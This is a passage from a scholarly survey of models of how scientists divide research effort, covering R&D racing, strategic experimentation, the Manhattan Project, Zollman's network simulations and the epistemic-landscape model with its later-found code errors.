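Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) shows how the timing of profits can lead to too little diversity in research. An alternative technology may be of little use today but valuable later, if demand changes. A firm that improves it now profits only if demand changes before another firm makes the improvement obsolete. If each year there is a 10% chance of the change and a 20% chance of being overtaken, the change comes first only about a third of the time. Firms therefore prefer work that pays off now, even though later improvements would have built on the neglected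 work. Acemoglu sees a partial remedy in researchers with unusual interests or beliefs, some of whom will work on the alternative anyway, so that cognitive diversity helps coordinate research.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study how researchers divide themselves among different problems rather than among approaches to one problem. They find that too many researchers work on the problems with the highest returns, partly because of the crowding that appeared among Kitcher's prize-seekers and partly because researchers tackle good problems too soon. In their example, one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem in a given period, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. With one period left, the expected value is 1.5 whether both work on the more valuable problem or they divide. With two periods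 left, dividing first is worth 2.55 and starting together on the more valuable problem is worth 2.50, because if that problem is left unsolved, they can still work on it in the second period. But a researcher deciding alone expects 1.25 from joining the more valuable problem and 0.90 from the other, so both choose the more valuable one, a loss of only 2%. In a larger model in which researchers are not reassigned, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that an ideal division would produce up to about 20% more value than competition does, and they expect the losses from bad timing to be much greater.

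Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, instead find that firms race toward easy projects of lower value. They also find an opposite pull toward difficult inventions from which a firm can keep more of the benefit. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, show how the number of competitors affects the race. In their pandemic example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug 6, but whichever is invented second loses half its value. The total value is therefore 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does.

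Suppose each firm's yearly rate of discovery is 0.1 if it works on the vaccine and 0.2 if it works on the drug, and each discounts the future at 5% a year. By the model's formula, society does better if every firm starts with the vaccine, whether there are two firms or three. With two firms, neither gains by switching to the drug, because staying is worth 5.07 to each and switching 4.95. With three, staying is worth 3.65 and switching 3.71, so they do not all stay with the vaccine. When there are more competitors, each firm is less likely to win the second race, so it has more reason to try to win the first one quickly.

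Bryan and colleagues then fitted a model to the projects that firms started in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They estimated that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. Most of that gap arose because firms expected to capture too little of a vaccine's social value, and only about 10% remained when the researchers assumed that firms captured all of it. Racing seems to have been the smaller problem in this case. The estimate depends on the model's account of how valuable and difficult vaccines looked at the time.

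Hopenhayn and Squintani measure a problem's return by its value multiplied by how quickly a researcher can expect to solve it, less the cost, so an easy problem can also have a high return. This definition resolves much of the apparent disagreement between the conclusion that researchers work too much on valuable problems and the conclusion that they work too much on easy ones. The remaining difference comes from what the models assume happens when researchers switch projects or work on the same one. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that researchers in Bryan and Lemus's model can switch projects for free and never duplicate one another's work, so the ideal plan puts everyone on the best project and then moves everyone to the next. In that model, crowding onto the most valuable project may therefore do no harm.

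They also differ about remedies. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that patents cannot correct the bias they describe, because it arises from nobody owning the unsolved problem, and a patent gives rights over a solution. They suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research. Bryan and Lemus argue that a policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. This is difficult, since a funder would have to judge the worth of research that nobody has done. An earlier abstract of their paper, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that patents and prizes may do worse than no policy.

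In all of these models, a researcher's private reward leaves out effects on other people, and in most of them the neglected work is slow or different from what rivals are doing. None of them shows that competition always favors the leading plan. A laboratory that cares about something other than winning would face different incentives.

### Waiting for others to explore

Laboratories in a race risk a rival finishing first, but when they publish results that all of them can use, each may do better to let another go first. Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. The standard models are Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) and Keller, Rady and Cripps's *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), in which several people face the same bandit problem and see one another's results. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl 2025) attributes the resulting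 free-rider problem to all the information being public.

When laboratories learn from each other's results, each has a reason to let another test an unproven direction, which can greatly reduce the chance that anyone tests it. Suppose a direction has a 30% chance of being good, and testing it means giving up 1 unit of a laboratory's usual output. If the direction is good, every laboratory that learns of it gains 4. A laboratory on its own expects to gain 1.2 from the test, which is more than it gives up, so it runs the test. Suppose instead that there are two laboratories, and each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. A laboratory that tests expects a net gain of 0.2, while one that waits expects 1.2 if the other tests. If they behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to test with a probability of 1/6, because waiting is then also worth 0.2. The chance that anyone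 tests the direction falls from 100% with one laboratory to 31% with two and 18% with ten.

The laboratories could avoid this by agreeing who will go first. If one always tests and the other always waits, neither gains by changing, though the one that tests is worse off than the other. Keller, Rady and Cripps found that people can do better by taking turns than by all following the same strategy, but that they still explore less than would be best for the group. If the chance that the direction is good were 20%, agreeing on turns would not be enough. A test would be worth 1.6 to the two laboratories together but only 0.8 to the one that ran it, so someone else would have to share the cost.

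Bolton and Harris also identified an opposing effect, in which someone may explore more because an encouraging result will persuade others to explore, giving her more results to learn from. This requires that a good result leave some uncertainty about the option. In Keller, Rady and Cripps's model, a single success proves that the option is good, so the effect disappears.

Free-riding and racing need different remedies. A prize for the first success gives laboratories a reason to stop waiting for each other's results, but it also restores the incentive to choose quick projects and follow the leading plan. Paying directly for exploration avoids this problem if the funder can tell whether a laboratory is exploring.

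### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of parallel research is the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a uranium bomb needs the much rarer uranium-235, which is hard to separate because the two are chemically almost identical. The project considered three ways to enrich uranium: forcing a gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), bending beams of charged atoms with magnets (electromagnetic separation), and spinning a gas in centrifuges. It also considered two kinds of reactor for making plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

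Scherer reports that in May 1942 officials expected each of the five methods to cost about $100 million, and that the project carried four of them into production. The ranking of the methods had changed several times since 1940. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge had looked best, but the project canceled the centrifuge plant in November 1942 after the method proved intractable. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The project also supported two bomb designs, and the plutonium design was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

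This fits Nelson's conditions in several ways. Speed was extremely important, early estimates were unreliable, and officials could drop a method after learning more about it. If they had backed only one of the two favorites of December 1941, they might have chosen the centrifuge. But the case differs from the calculation for choosing a single best path, because officials combined several methods to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

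The Manhattan Project does not prove that parallel research was necessary, because nobody knows how quickly it would have succeeded with fewer methods and more money for each, or whether the extra methods justified their cost. It is also a single case that became famous because it succeeded, and judging how often the strategy succeeds would require a list of expensive parallel programs that failed. Even the decision to drop the centrifuge is hard to assess. Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries, so it may have been the wrong choice for a wartime deadline but a good one over a longer period. Researchers on the project could also measure how much uranium-235 a method had produced, which made comparing methods far easier than in fields where researchers disagree about what counts as progress.

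## Simulated networks of scientists who share results

The officials running the Manhattan Project could see every team's results, but scientists in an ordinary field learn about each other's work from papers, talks and conversations, so some hear of a result long before others do. Researchers use network models to study how this exchange affects how long a community keeps testing more than one approach. The models include no prizes and no funder. Each scientist works on whatever she thinks best, so the community divides its labor only while its members disagree.

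### Zollman's model

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal (1998) for small groups. In the model, doctors can use an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, or a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor 2017), the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

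Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round she gives 1,000 patients the new treatment if her belief is above one half and the old one if it is below. She then sees her own results and those of her neighbors, the people with whom she has a link, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule. Results from the old treatment teach her nothing new. If s of n patients recover on the new treatment, she multiplies her odds that it is better by

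(0.501/0.499)^(2s − n).

A belief of 0.50 rises to 0.54 after 520 recoveries and falls to 0.46 after 480. Although the new treatment is better, about 46% of batches have fewer than 500 recoveries by chance and so count against it.

A run ends in success when every doctor is more than 99.99% sure that the new treatment is better. It ends in failure when they are all using the old one, since nobody is then producing evidence that could change their minds.

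Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers whose beliefs in the new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it. Each test has a 60% chance of pointing the right way, so the chance that both point the wrong way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If both do and everyone sees the results, the four beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tests the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have kept testing it.

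Suppose these researchers go on testing in the same way for as long as any of them favors the new treatment. If they share everything, the group gives up when its most optimistic member does, which has a probability of 4/9, or 44%, by a standard result on random walks. If the two optimists worked in isolation, they would give up with probabilities of 2/3 and 4/9, so the chance that both did would be 8/27, or 30%. But the two skeptics would then never hear of a success and would use the worse treatment forever. The researchers need to be separate enough that one unlucky run does not discourage them all, while still sharing enough for everyone to eventually learn of any success.

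### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Bala and Goyal had studied infinite populations. If people stand in an endless line and each sees only their two immediate neighbors, they are certain to settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. They are no longer certain to do so if everyone can also see the same few people, called the "royal family", because bad luck in that group can mislead everybody at once.

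Zollman compared three networks of up to about ten people. In a cycle, each person has two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle in which one person also has a link to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. The cycle was the most reliable and the complete network the least. With ten doctors and the settings above, the cycle reaches the truth in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%. The Zollman effect is the finding that a simulated community can reach the truth more often when its members see fewer of each other's results.

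The complete network is much faster. On average, a batch of results from the new treatment adds 0.008 to the logarithm of a doctor's odds, and she needs to add 9.2 to get from even odds to a probability of 99.99%, which takes about 1,150 batches. Ten doctors who all use the new treatment and share everything collect that many in 115 rounds. A doctor on a cycle sees only three batches a round, so she needs about 380 rounds.

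Zollman then ran every possible network of three to six people, 10,000 times each. Among the six-person networks, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The best predictor of a network's reliability was the share of possible links it had, and networks with fewer links were more reliable. Four of the five most reliable networks would have split in two if they had lost any single link, while the five fastest had all or nearly all possible links. Inequality in the number of links per person did not correlate with success, so the royal family seems to do harm by spreading results widely, and its central position seems to matter little.

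Part of the explanation is that people in sparse networks switch treatments less often. After disappointing results from the new treatment, about four times as many people switched in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in the complete network.

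All these figures come from runs in which the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and extra links only speed this up. The case for sparse networks therefore depends on how often new ideas are improvements. If one in ten is, the cycle's advantage of 8 percentage points applies to a tenth of cases, but the community learns more slowly in all of them.

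### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the 1870s, researchers considered two explanations, bacteria and excess acid. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarizes the usual account, in which scientists investigated both until 1954 without decisively confirming or refuting either. That year a prominent gastroenterologist, E. Palmer, reported examining stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and finding no bacteria living in the stomach. He concluded that the bacteria seen earlier came from contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis and worked on controlling acid.

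A few people continued to pursue the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall had so much trouble persuading other scientists that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers. On this account, the scientific community lost about thirty years because everyone heard about one misleading study and believed it.

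Palmer's study may not have led medical researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined what medical researchers had published about the causes of ulcers in the decade before his paper, and concluded that these researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis. If so, the best-known real example of the Zollman effect is not an example of it.

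The case fits the model poorly even if Palmer was as influential as the usual account says. Doctors in the model go wrong through bad luck in sampling, which larger samples would correct. Palmer went wrong because he used a stain that shows these bacteria badly, so examining ten thousand patients instead of one thousand would not have corrected his error. His field needed someone to use a different stain. The case therefore supports variety in methods, which restricting the circulation of results would at best produce indirectly.

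### Stubbornness and transient diversity

In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which scientists do not know the success rate of either method. Each scientist's starting belief about a method is equivalent to having already seen a random number of successes and failures, each between zero and four in the basic version. A scientist can get stuck on the worse method even without bad luck. If she thinks one method works 25% of the time and another 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%, the second will perform as she expects and she will never try the first. The cycle again did best and the complete network worst.

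Zollman then made the scientists more stubborn by raising the upper limit on those imaginary results. Suppose a scientist's first 1,000 trials produce 480 successes. If her starting belief counts as two successes and two failures, her estimate falls from 50% to 48.0%. If it counts as 3,500 of each, her estimate falls only to 49.75%. Zollman called such beliefs extreme because they are firmly held, even when the estimate itself is moderate.

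With seven scientists, raising the limit to 1,000 changed little. At about 3,000 the three networks were equally reliable, and at the highest limits, around 7,000, the complete network was clearly the best. Stubborn scientists keep testing an option despite a bad run, so they no longer need protection from one another's results. But they need a lot of evidence to change their minds, and a cycle supplies it too slowly. In many cycles, stubborn scientists had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

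Limited communication and stubbornness therefore each help on their own, but together they can prevent agreement. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, in which its members pursue different approaches long enough to test them and then come to agree. Kitcher's chemists face a different problem, because they have to be divided well among the approaches but never have to agree on one afterwards.

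### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman believed the three networks would rank the same however much the treatments differed. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this with at least 10,000 runs at each setting. They varied the success rate of the better treatment from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the community from 4 to 100. They found no Zollman effect at most of these settings. The table shows the results for ten scientists who each run 1,000 trials per round. The middle column follows from the binomial distribution.

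| Success rate of the new treatment | Batches that count against it | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none detected |

Larger communities also have less to gain from a sparser network, because they collect more evidence in each round. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle succeeded every time but took 1,977 rounds, about 100 times as long, which few funders would accept to avoid a failure rate of less than 1%.

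At the original settings, a doctor who picks the worse treatment loses only one recovery in a thousand, but the effect also appears with larger differences between treatments if the batches are smaller. The evidence in a batch grows in proportion to its size and to the square of the difference between the treatments, so ten trials of a treatment that is one percentage point better provide as much evidence, on average, as 1,000 trials of one that is a tenth of a point better. A field that relies on small studies could therefore face the problem even when the difference between treatments is large enough to matter.

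Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model. They object mainly to the remedy of restricting communication, because a community would have to do so exactly when good data are already scarce. They suggest requiring more evidence before a field accepts or rejects a theory, or having some scientists keep investigating both options. Either would protect the better option while letting everyone use all the data. They are also less confident than before that the effect is common in real science, because nobody knows which model or settings describe a given field.

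Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, started from the 2010 version of the model and replaced its assumptions about what makes a theory successful, how scientists interact, and how they judge which theory to work on. Whether the number of links made a difference, and how much, then depended heavily on the circumstances. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* goes further, arguing that simulations of this kind cannot support conclusions about actual science until modelers have tested their robustness much more thoroughly. In his later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) writes that there is no unequivocal answer even to whether more connections are good or bad for reliable belief, though he thinks models and experiments do give robust answers once the learning problem is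 specified.

### Scientists who sometimes test the option they doubt

Scientists in Zollman's model always choose the option that currently looks best, which is pure exploitation. Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman (2016) relaxed this assumption in a model that Rosenstock and colleagues describe and rerun. Eight scientists keep track of the average payoff of each of two options. In each round, a scientist takes the option with the higher average with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The worse option always pays 0. The better option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9. Over fifty tries, its average falls below zero 22% of the time, which makes it look like the worse option.

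Scientists on a cycle earned more than those in a complete network when ε was small (5%), but less when it was large (35%). The reversal makes sense because if scientists keep trying the option they doubt, a bad run cannot stop them from gathering evidence about it, and sharing then has only advantages. Both differences shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues raised the mean payoff or reduced the spread. With a mean of 4, a batch of fifty almost never averages below zero.

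This weakens the case for limiting communication more than the results about easy problems do, because it also applies to hard problems. In Zollman's model, the harm comes from combining full sharing with a refusal to explore. But Kummerfeld and Zollman expect individual scientists to explore too little because they free-ride on each other's exploration, as in the models of strategic experimentation. They think funders and prize-giving bodies could help make up the difference.

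### Ways to promote transient diversity

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) compare seven mechanisms that preserve diversity in network models and ask which of them a real community should encourage. They favor some and reject others, but do not rank all seven in strict order.

| Source of diversity | How it works in the models | Wu and O’Connor's judgment |
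|---|---|---|
| Funding for exploratory work | Some scientists test less promising options | Encourage |
| Distrust between social groups | Each group discounts the other's results | Increase demographic diversity, but do not encourage distrust |
| Secret industrial research | Companies read public results but withhold their own | Require companies to share |
| Ignoring marginalized scientists | The dominant group learns more slowly, and the others learn from its mistakes | Oppose, and promote marginalized scientists' work |
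| Limited communication | Bad luck stays local | Reject as a general policy |
| Stubbornness | Scientists keep testing after bad results | Do not promote |
| Confirmation bias | People are more likely to engage with evidence that fits their beliefs | Do not promote |

Wu and O'Connor prefer to give most of the money to the most promising theories and reserve smaller sums for others. This comes closest to the best strategies for a single person facing a bandit problem, who mostly takes the best-looking option and occasionally tries another. Individual scientists need not keep switching, since a few laboratories can specialize in the less promising theories. Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting these laboratories with long-term grants and compensating their staff, who are less likely to get credit for a discovery. They acknowledge that the plan requires someone to know which theories are promising,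 and experts often disagree about this. It is also harder to carry out in fields with many separate funders.

The recommendations about industry and marginalized scientists have a weaker connection to diversity. In those models, a group benefits because it sees everyone's results while others see only some. Giving the others full access would let them share the benefit, but it would also make the community a complete network again, and the extra diversity would disappear. For industry, Wu and O'Connor mention a compromise that avoids this by letting companies keep research private for a fixed period before they must release it. Fairness is a stronger reason to listen to marginalized scientists, as is the chance that people with different backgrounds will propose ideas nobody else has considered. A model with two fixed options cannot represent such new ideas.

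Wu and O'Connor do see a use for temporary isolation. The four teams that produced images of a black hole from the Event Horizon Telescope's data worked separately, used different methods, and compared their images only at the end. Their agreement was more convincing because no team could have copied another's mistake. But all four were working on the same question, so isolation kept their checks independent without helping to keep rival theories under study.

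Diversity can also last too long. Strong confirmation bias, for example, can permanently split a simulated community into camps. Outside the models, Wu and O'Connor point to companies that exploited scientific disagreement to delay action on public health. In one case, tobacco interests funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Ethics also limits exploration in medicine, because a doctor who is confident that one treatment is better should not enroll patients in a trial of the other.

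Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare a partly different set of factors: network density, community size, the strength of starting beliefs, adaptive ways of learning, and weak ties between groups. They confirm that limiting links is only one way to avoid settling on a bad theory too soon, and find that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea beyond science and attributes the success of many methods of group problem solving to transient diversity. On that view, even errors in passing on a solution can help a group if they keep its members from agreeing too quickly.

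### Sharing evidence with like-minded people

The Zollman effect depends on the choice of what to test, because the doctors fail when they stop producing evidence about the better treatment. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) shows that sharing can do harm even when nobody makes such a choice. Each of its 100 simulated people starts with one piece of evidence about which of two claims is true and knows how reliable it is. No more evidence arrives. People meet in pairs and pass on up to a fixed number of pieces. They honestly share their best evidence, selecting pieces for each side in proportion to how strongly they believe that side. The recipients update by Bayes' rule.

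Sharing a lot of evidence produced the best results when people met at random, and even those who had started out wrong came to believe the truth. It produced the worst results when people mostly met others who already agreed with them, because they ended up in two camps that were each sure of opposite answers. Tight limits on sharing gave middling results in both cases.

For example, someone whose only evidence is 60% reliable and points the wrong way is 60% sure of the wrong answer. Two more pieces like it, from people who made the same mistake, raise her confidence to 77%, and ten raise it to 99%. She applies Bayes' rule correctly to each piece but doesn't account for having heard mainly from people on her own side.

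Stein and colleagues argue from this that designers of communication networks, such as social media platforms, should consider limits on sharing. Their results support mixing people with different views at least as strongly. Across all the simulations, greater capacity to share improved the average person's beliefs, but the tendency to meet like-minded people had a larger, harmful effect. Even in the worst conditions, people usually ended up somewhat better informed than they began. For a scientific field in which rival schools read mostly their own members' papers, the model gives more reason to encourage reading across schools than to reduce reading overall.

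The kind of information scientists share can matter as much as the amount. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) returns to phlogiston and oxygen with simulated chemists who consider both theories. Each chemist has a set of predictions for each theory and a degree of support for one over the other. In one experiment, the evidence changes to favor oxygen, but only 4 of the 24 chemists see it clearly. When the chemists told each other which theory they supported, the other 20 came to accept oxygen. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 made slightly better predictions but had not fully accepted oxygen by the end of the run. Because both theories always remain available and the chemists do not choose their experiments, the model cannot show whether keeping an unpopular theory alive leads to more discoveries.

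## Simulated searches of an epistemic landscape

Scientists in the network models choose between two treatments that are both available from the start. In most fields, there are far more possible approaches than anyone has tried, and a scientist learns how valuable an approach is by working on it or by reading the work of someone who has. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled this as a search of an epistemic landscape, where height represents the value of an approach. They had in mind topics that a specialist conference might cover, such as young children's pretend play. Research on such a topic continues after one group makes a discovery, unlike the race to find the structure of DNA, which ended when one group found it.

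### Controls, followers and mavericks

The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 patches with its opposite edges joined. Neighboring patches represent similar approaches. Most patches are worthless, and the valuable ones form two smooth hills. The simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground and move one patch at a time, without seeing the landscape as a whole. Visiting a patch uses no resources, and scientists always learn its true value without reducing that value for later visitors.

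Weisberg and Muldoon compared three types of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, step back and turn in a random direction when it falls, and occasionally change direction on level ground. Followers move to the highest neighboring patch that someone has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise, they try an unvisited neighboring patch. Mavericks prefer unvisited neighboring patches and turn back only when their last step took them downhill.

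Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking a mean of 80 cycles. Every scientist gets one turn per cycle. Ten controls found both peaks in 95% of runs, but the successful groups took a mean of 6,075 cycles. No group of ten followers found both peaks, and only 3% of these groups found even one.

Weisberg and Muldoon measured "epistemic progress", the share of patches with nonzero value that someone has visited, because good work also happens below the peaks. A community of 400 followers stopped improving at 0.17, while 400 mavericks reached 0.90 within 200 cycles.

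Their most influential claim concerns mixed communities. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised progress from 0.17 to 0.28. They call this a 165% increase, but it is a 65% increase, since 0.28 is 165% of 0.17. They argued that the mavericks stimulated the followers as well as making discoveries themselves, because ten mavericks added 0.11 to a community of 400 followers but only 0.08 to a community of 100. If the gain came only from the mavericks' own work, it should have been no larger in the bigger community. But ten mavericks with no followers reached 0.12 in the same 500 cycles, so neither gain is more than they could have produced alone.

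Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks. Their simulation does not directly support this. As Thoma points out, a community made up entirely of mavericks did best on their own measures. They justify keeping followers by arguing that mavericks cost more, because mavericks cannot borrow techniques and equipment from people doing similar work. That is plausible, but their model does not include costs.

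### Errors in the code

Alexander and colleagues were suspicious of the controls' results because much cruder rules did better. They simulated scientists who walk in a straight line forever and ignore what they find. On a grid with joined edges, a line at almost any angle eventually crosses every patch. Ten of these scientists found both peaks in 99.8% of runs, in a mean of 1,855 steps. Ten who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it took a mean of 249 steps.

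The difference came from how the original program moved controls. The published rule is ambiguous, but as Alexander and colleagues read it, a control on flat ground takes a step every cycle. In the program, it stood still 98% of the time, so it took one step every fifty cycles on average. Mavericks had no such delay. The comparison of 80 cycles with 6,075 is therefore weak evidence about the merits of avoiding other people's work.

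The followers' problem arose because the program tested for "greater than or equal to", whereas the published rule moves a follower to a visited patch only if its value is greater than that of her own. A follower alone on flat ground sees no visited patches nearby, so she steps to a random neighbor. The patch she just left now counts as a visited neighbor, and its value of zero equals that of her current patch, so she goes back. The same test then sends her forward again, and she spends the rest of the run moving between the two patches. Only followers who started next to a hill had much chance of climbing it, which also explains why the rare groups of followers that found both peaks did so quickly.

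Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and reran the simulation. The table gives the results for ten scientists of the same type. The mean times cover successful runs.

| Type | Found both peaks, original program | Mean cycles, original program | Found both peaks, repaired program | Mean cycles, repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
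| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

With the errors corrected, controls were faster and more reliable than mavericks, whereas they had been far slower in the original program. With 200 scientists, controls had visited 84% of the valuable patches after 200 cycles, compared with 51% for mavericks and 29% for followers. Part of the change came from the mavericks, who did worse than in the original program even though Alexander and colleagues trace the errors to the control and follower rules. The corrected controls would still have been more reliable than the original mavericks, but not faster.

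To test whether mavericks stimulate followers, Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups' discoveries separately. With the program corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable patches on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The whole gain in the mixed community came from the mavericks' own discoveries. If anything, the followers hindered the mavericks, because the share that the 50 mavericks explored fell from 19% alongside 100 followers to 12% alongside 400. In the original program, mavericks may well have freed some followers from their loops, but correctly programmed followers would not have been stuck in them.

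Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the model in a different language, FreePascal. They obtained much the same results as the original and concluded that its computing mechanism was correct. This is compatible with the errors, because they had also noticed the "greater than or equal to" test and deliberately kept it. Their replication rules out a fault in the original software, but it cannot show that the program followed the published rule.

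They then tried two other rules for followers. The first, like the published rule, lets followers move only to visited patches of greater value, and it made them about ten times as efficient. The second lets followers move to patches of equal value but never back to a patch they have visited themselves, and it made them about fifteen times as efficient. In this version of the model, both kinds of follower outperformed the controls but not the mavericks. The choice of rule mattered most when mavericks made up 15% of the community or less. Weisberg and Muldoon had recommended a small number of mavericks because of cost, but gave no figure.

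Mixed communities made more progress when they contained more mavericks, under every rule that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tried. They take this as a sign that mavericks lead followers to better parts of the landscape. But their figures are for whole communities, and would look the same if the mavericks had simply made more discoveries themselves. The separate counts for mavericks and followers are better evidence, and they show no sign that mavericks helped followers.

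### How well a uniform community can do

Alexander and colleagues also designed their own rule, based on models of how fish and birds move in groups. Each "swarm" scientist watches two zones around her. If someone ahead is inside the zone of repulsion, she swerves to avoid them. Otherwise, she turns toward the average direction of the people in her zone of orientation. Then she takes a step. This represents a researcher who keeps up with the trends in her area but avoids exactly duplicating a colleague's work. On a hill, she also has a small chance at each step (3% in one version and 1.5% in the other) of a flash of insight that points her toward the nearest peak.

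Swarm scientists did especially well when the zone of repulsion was the larger of the two. A hundred of these scientists found both peaks in every run, in a mean of 41 cycles, and had explored 86% of the valuable patches after 200. A hundred mavericks took 54 cycles and explored 37%. The comparison of patches explored is unfair, as Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, because mavericks stop when they reach a peak and swarm scientists keep moving.

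All the members of a swarm use the same rule, yet they spread out well, so a community can coordinate its work without cognitive diversity. The flashes of insight weaken the example somewhat, since they give swarm members information about the peaks that no other type of scientist gets. The repaired controls support the same conclusion without that information. A hundred of them, ignoring one another completely, took 42 cycles, almost exactly as long as the swarm. Neither result shows that a mixture could not do better still, and Alexander and colleagues claim only that the original model gives no reason to expect that it would.

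### Explorers and extractors

Thoma thinks that mixing does help and that the original model failed to show this because of two implausible assumptions. She illustrates her view with the revolution in economics that followed John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Keynes supplied a radically new approach, but his book lacked formal models, and younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson worked out its implications. Hicks built on the *General Theory* rather than repeating it, whereas a follower in the original model spends much of her time revisiting patches where nothing is left to discover.

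Thoma's other objection is that the scientists are too short-sighted. They see and move only one patch at a time. If a cycle lasts about two months, scientists know nothing of work they could be doing themselves four months later.

Her model therefore has two types of scientist, both of whom avoid repeating others' work. Explorers go to the unvisited patch farthest from other people's work, and climb hills when no such work is nearby. Extractors go to the unvisited patch closest to the best discovery someone else has made. Both can see and move up to a set distance, which Thoma varies. She measures success by the share of the landscape's total value that the community has found, so a patch near a peak counts for more than one at the foot of a hill.

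Mixing explorers and extractors did not help when scientists could see and move only one patch. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, while an even mixture had found 8%. Once the distance reached three patches, mixed communities did best and explorers on their own did worst, and the advantage of mixing grew as the distance increased to ten.

In Thoma's model, dividing labor between explorers and extractors helps only if scientists are flexible enough to change topics and know enough about work unlike their own. Extractors are useful when they can find out what a successful explorer has discovered and move to that part of the landscape. If they can see only one patch, they can do this only when a successful explorer passes right beside them. Thoma varied knowledge and flexibility together, so the model cannot show which matters more. The answer would matter in practice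 because better literature reviews might improve scientists' knowledge of other work without making them more flexible.

Even at a distance of ten patches, the mixed community's average lead was smaller over extractors alone than over explorers alone. Much of the benefit of adding explorers was that results varied less. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation of the share found was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a community with 40% explorers. When scientists could move anywhere on the landscape, mixing still helped, but overall progress slowed because the extractors all went to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

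Individual explorers do badly in this arrangement. At a distance of ten, an extractor found more than four times as much value as an explorer, so a scientist who wanted only to make valuable discoveries would be an extractor. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may compensate for this. Kitcher's prize similarly draws chemists to the method less likely to succeed. However, Thoma's model fixes the number of explorers, so it cannot show whether such rewards would attract too few or too many.

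### Topics that run out

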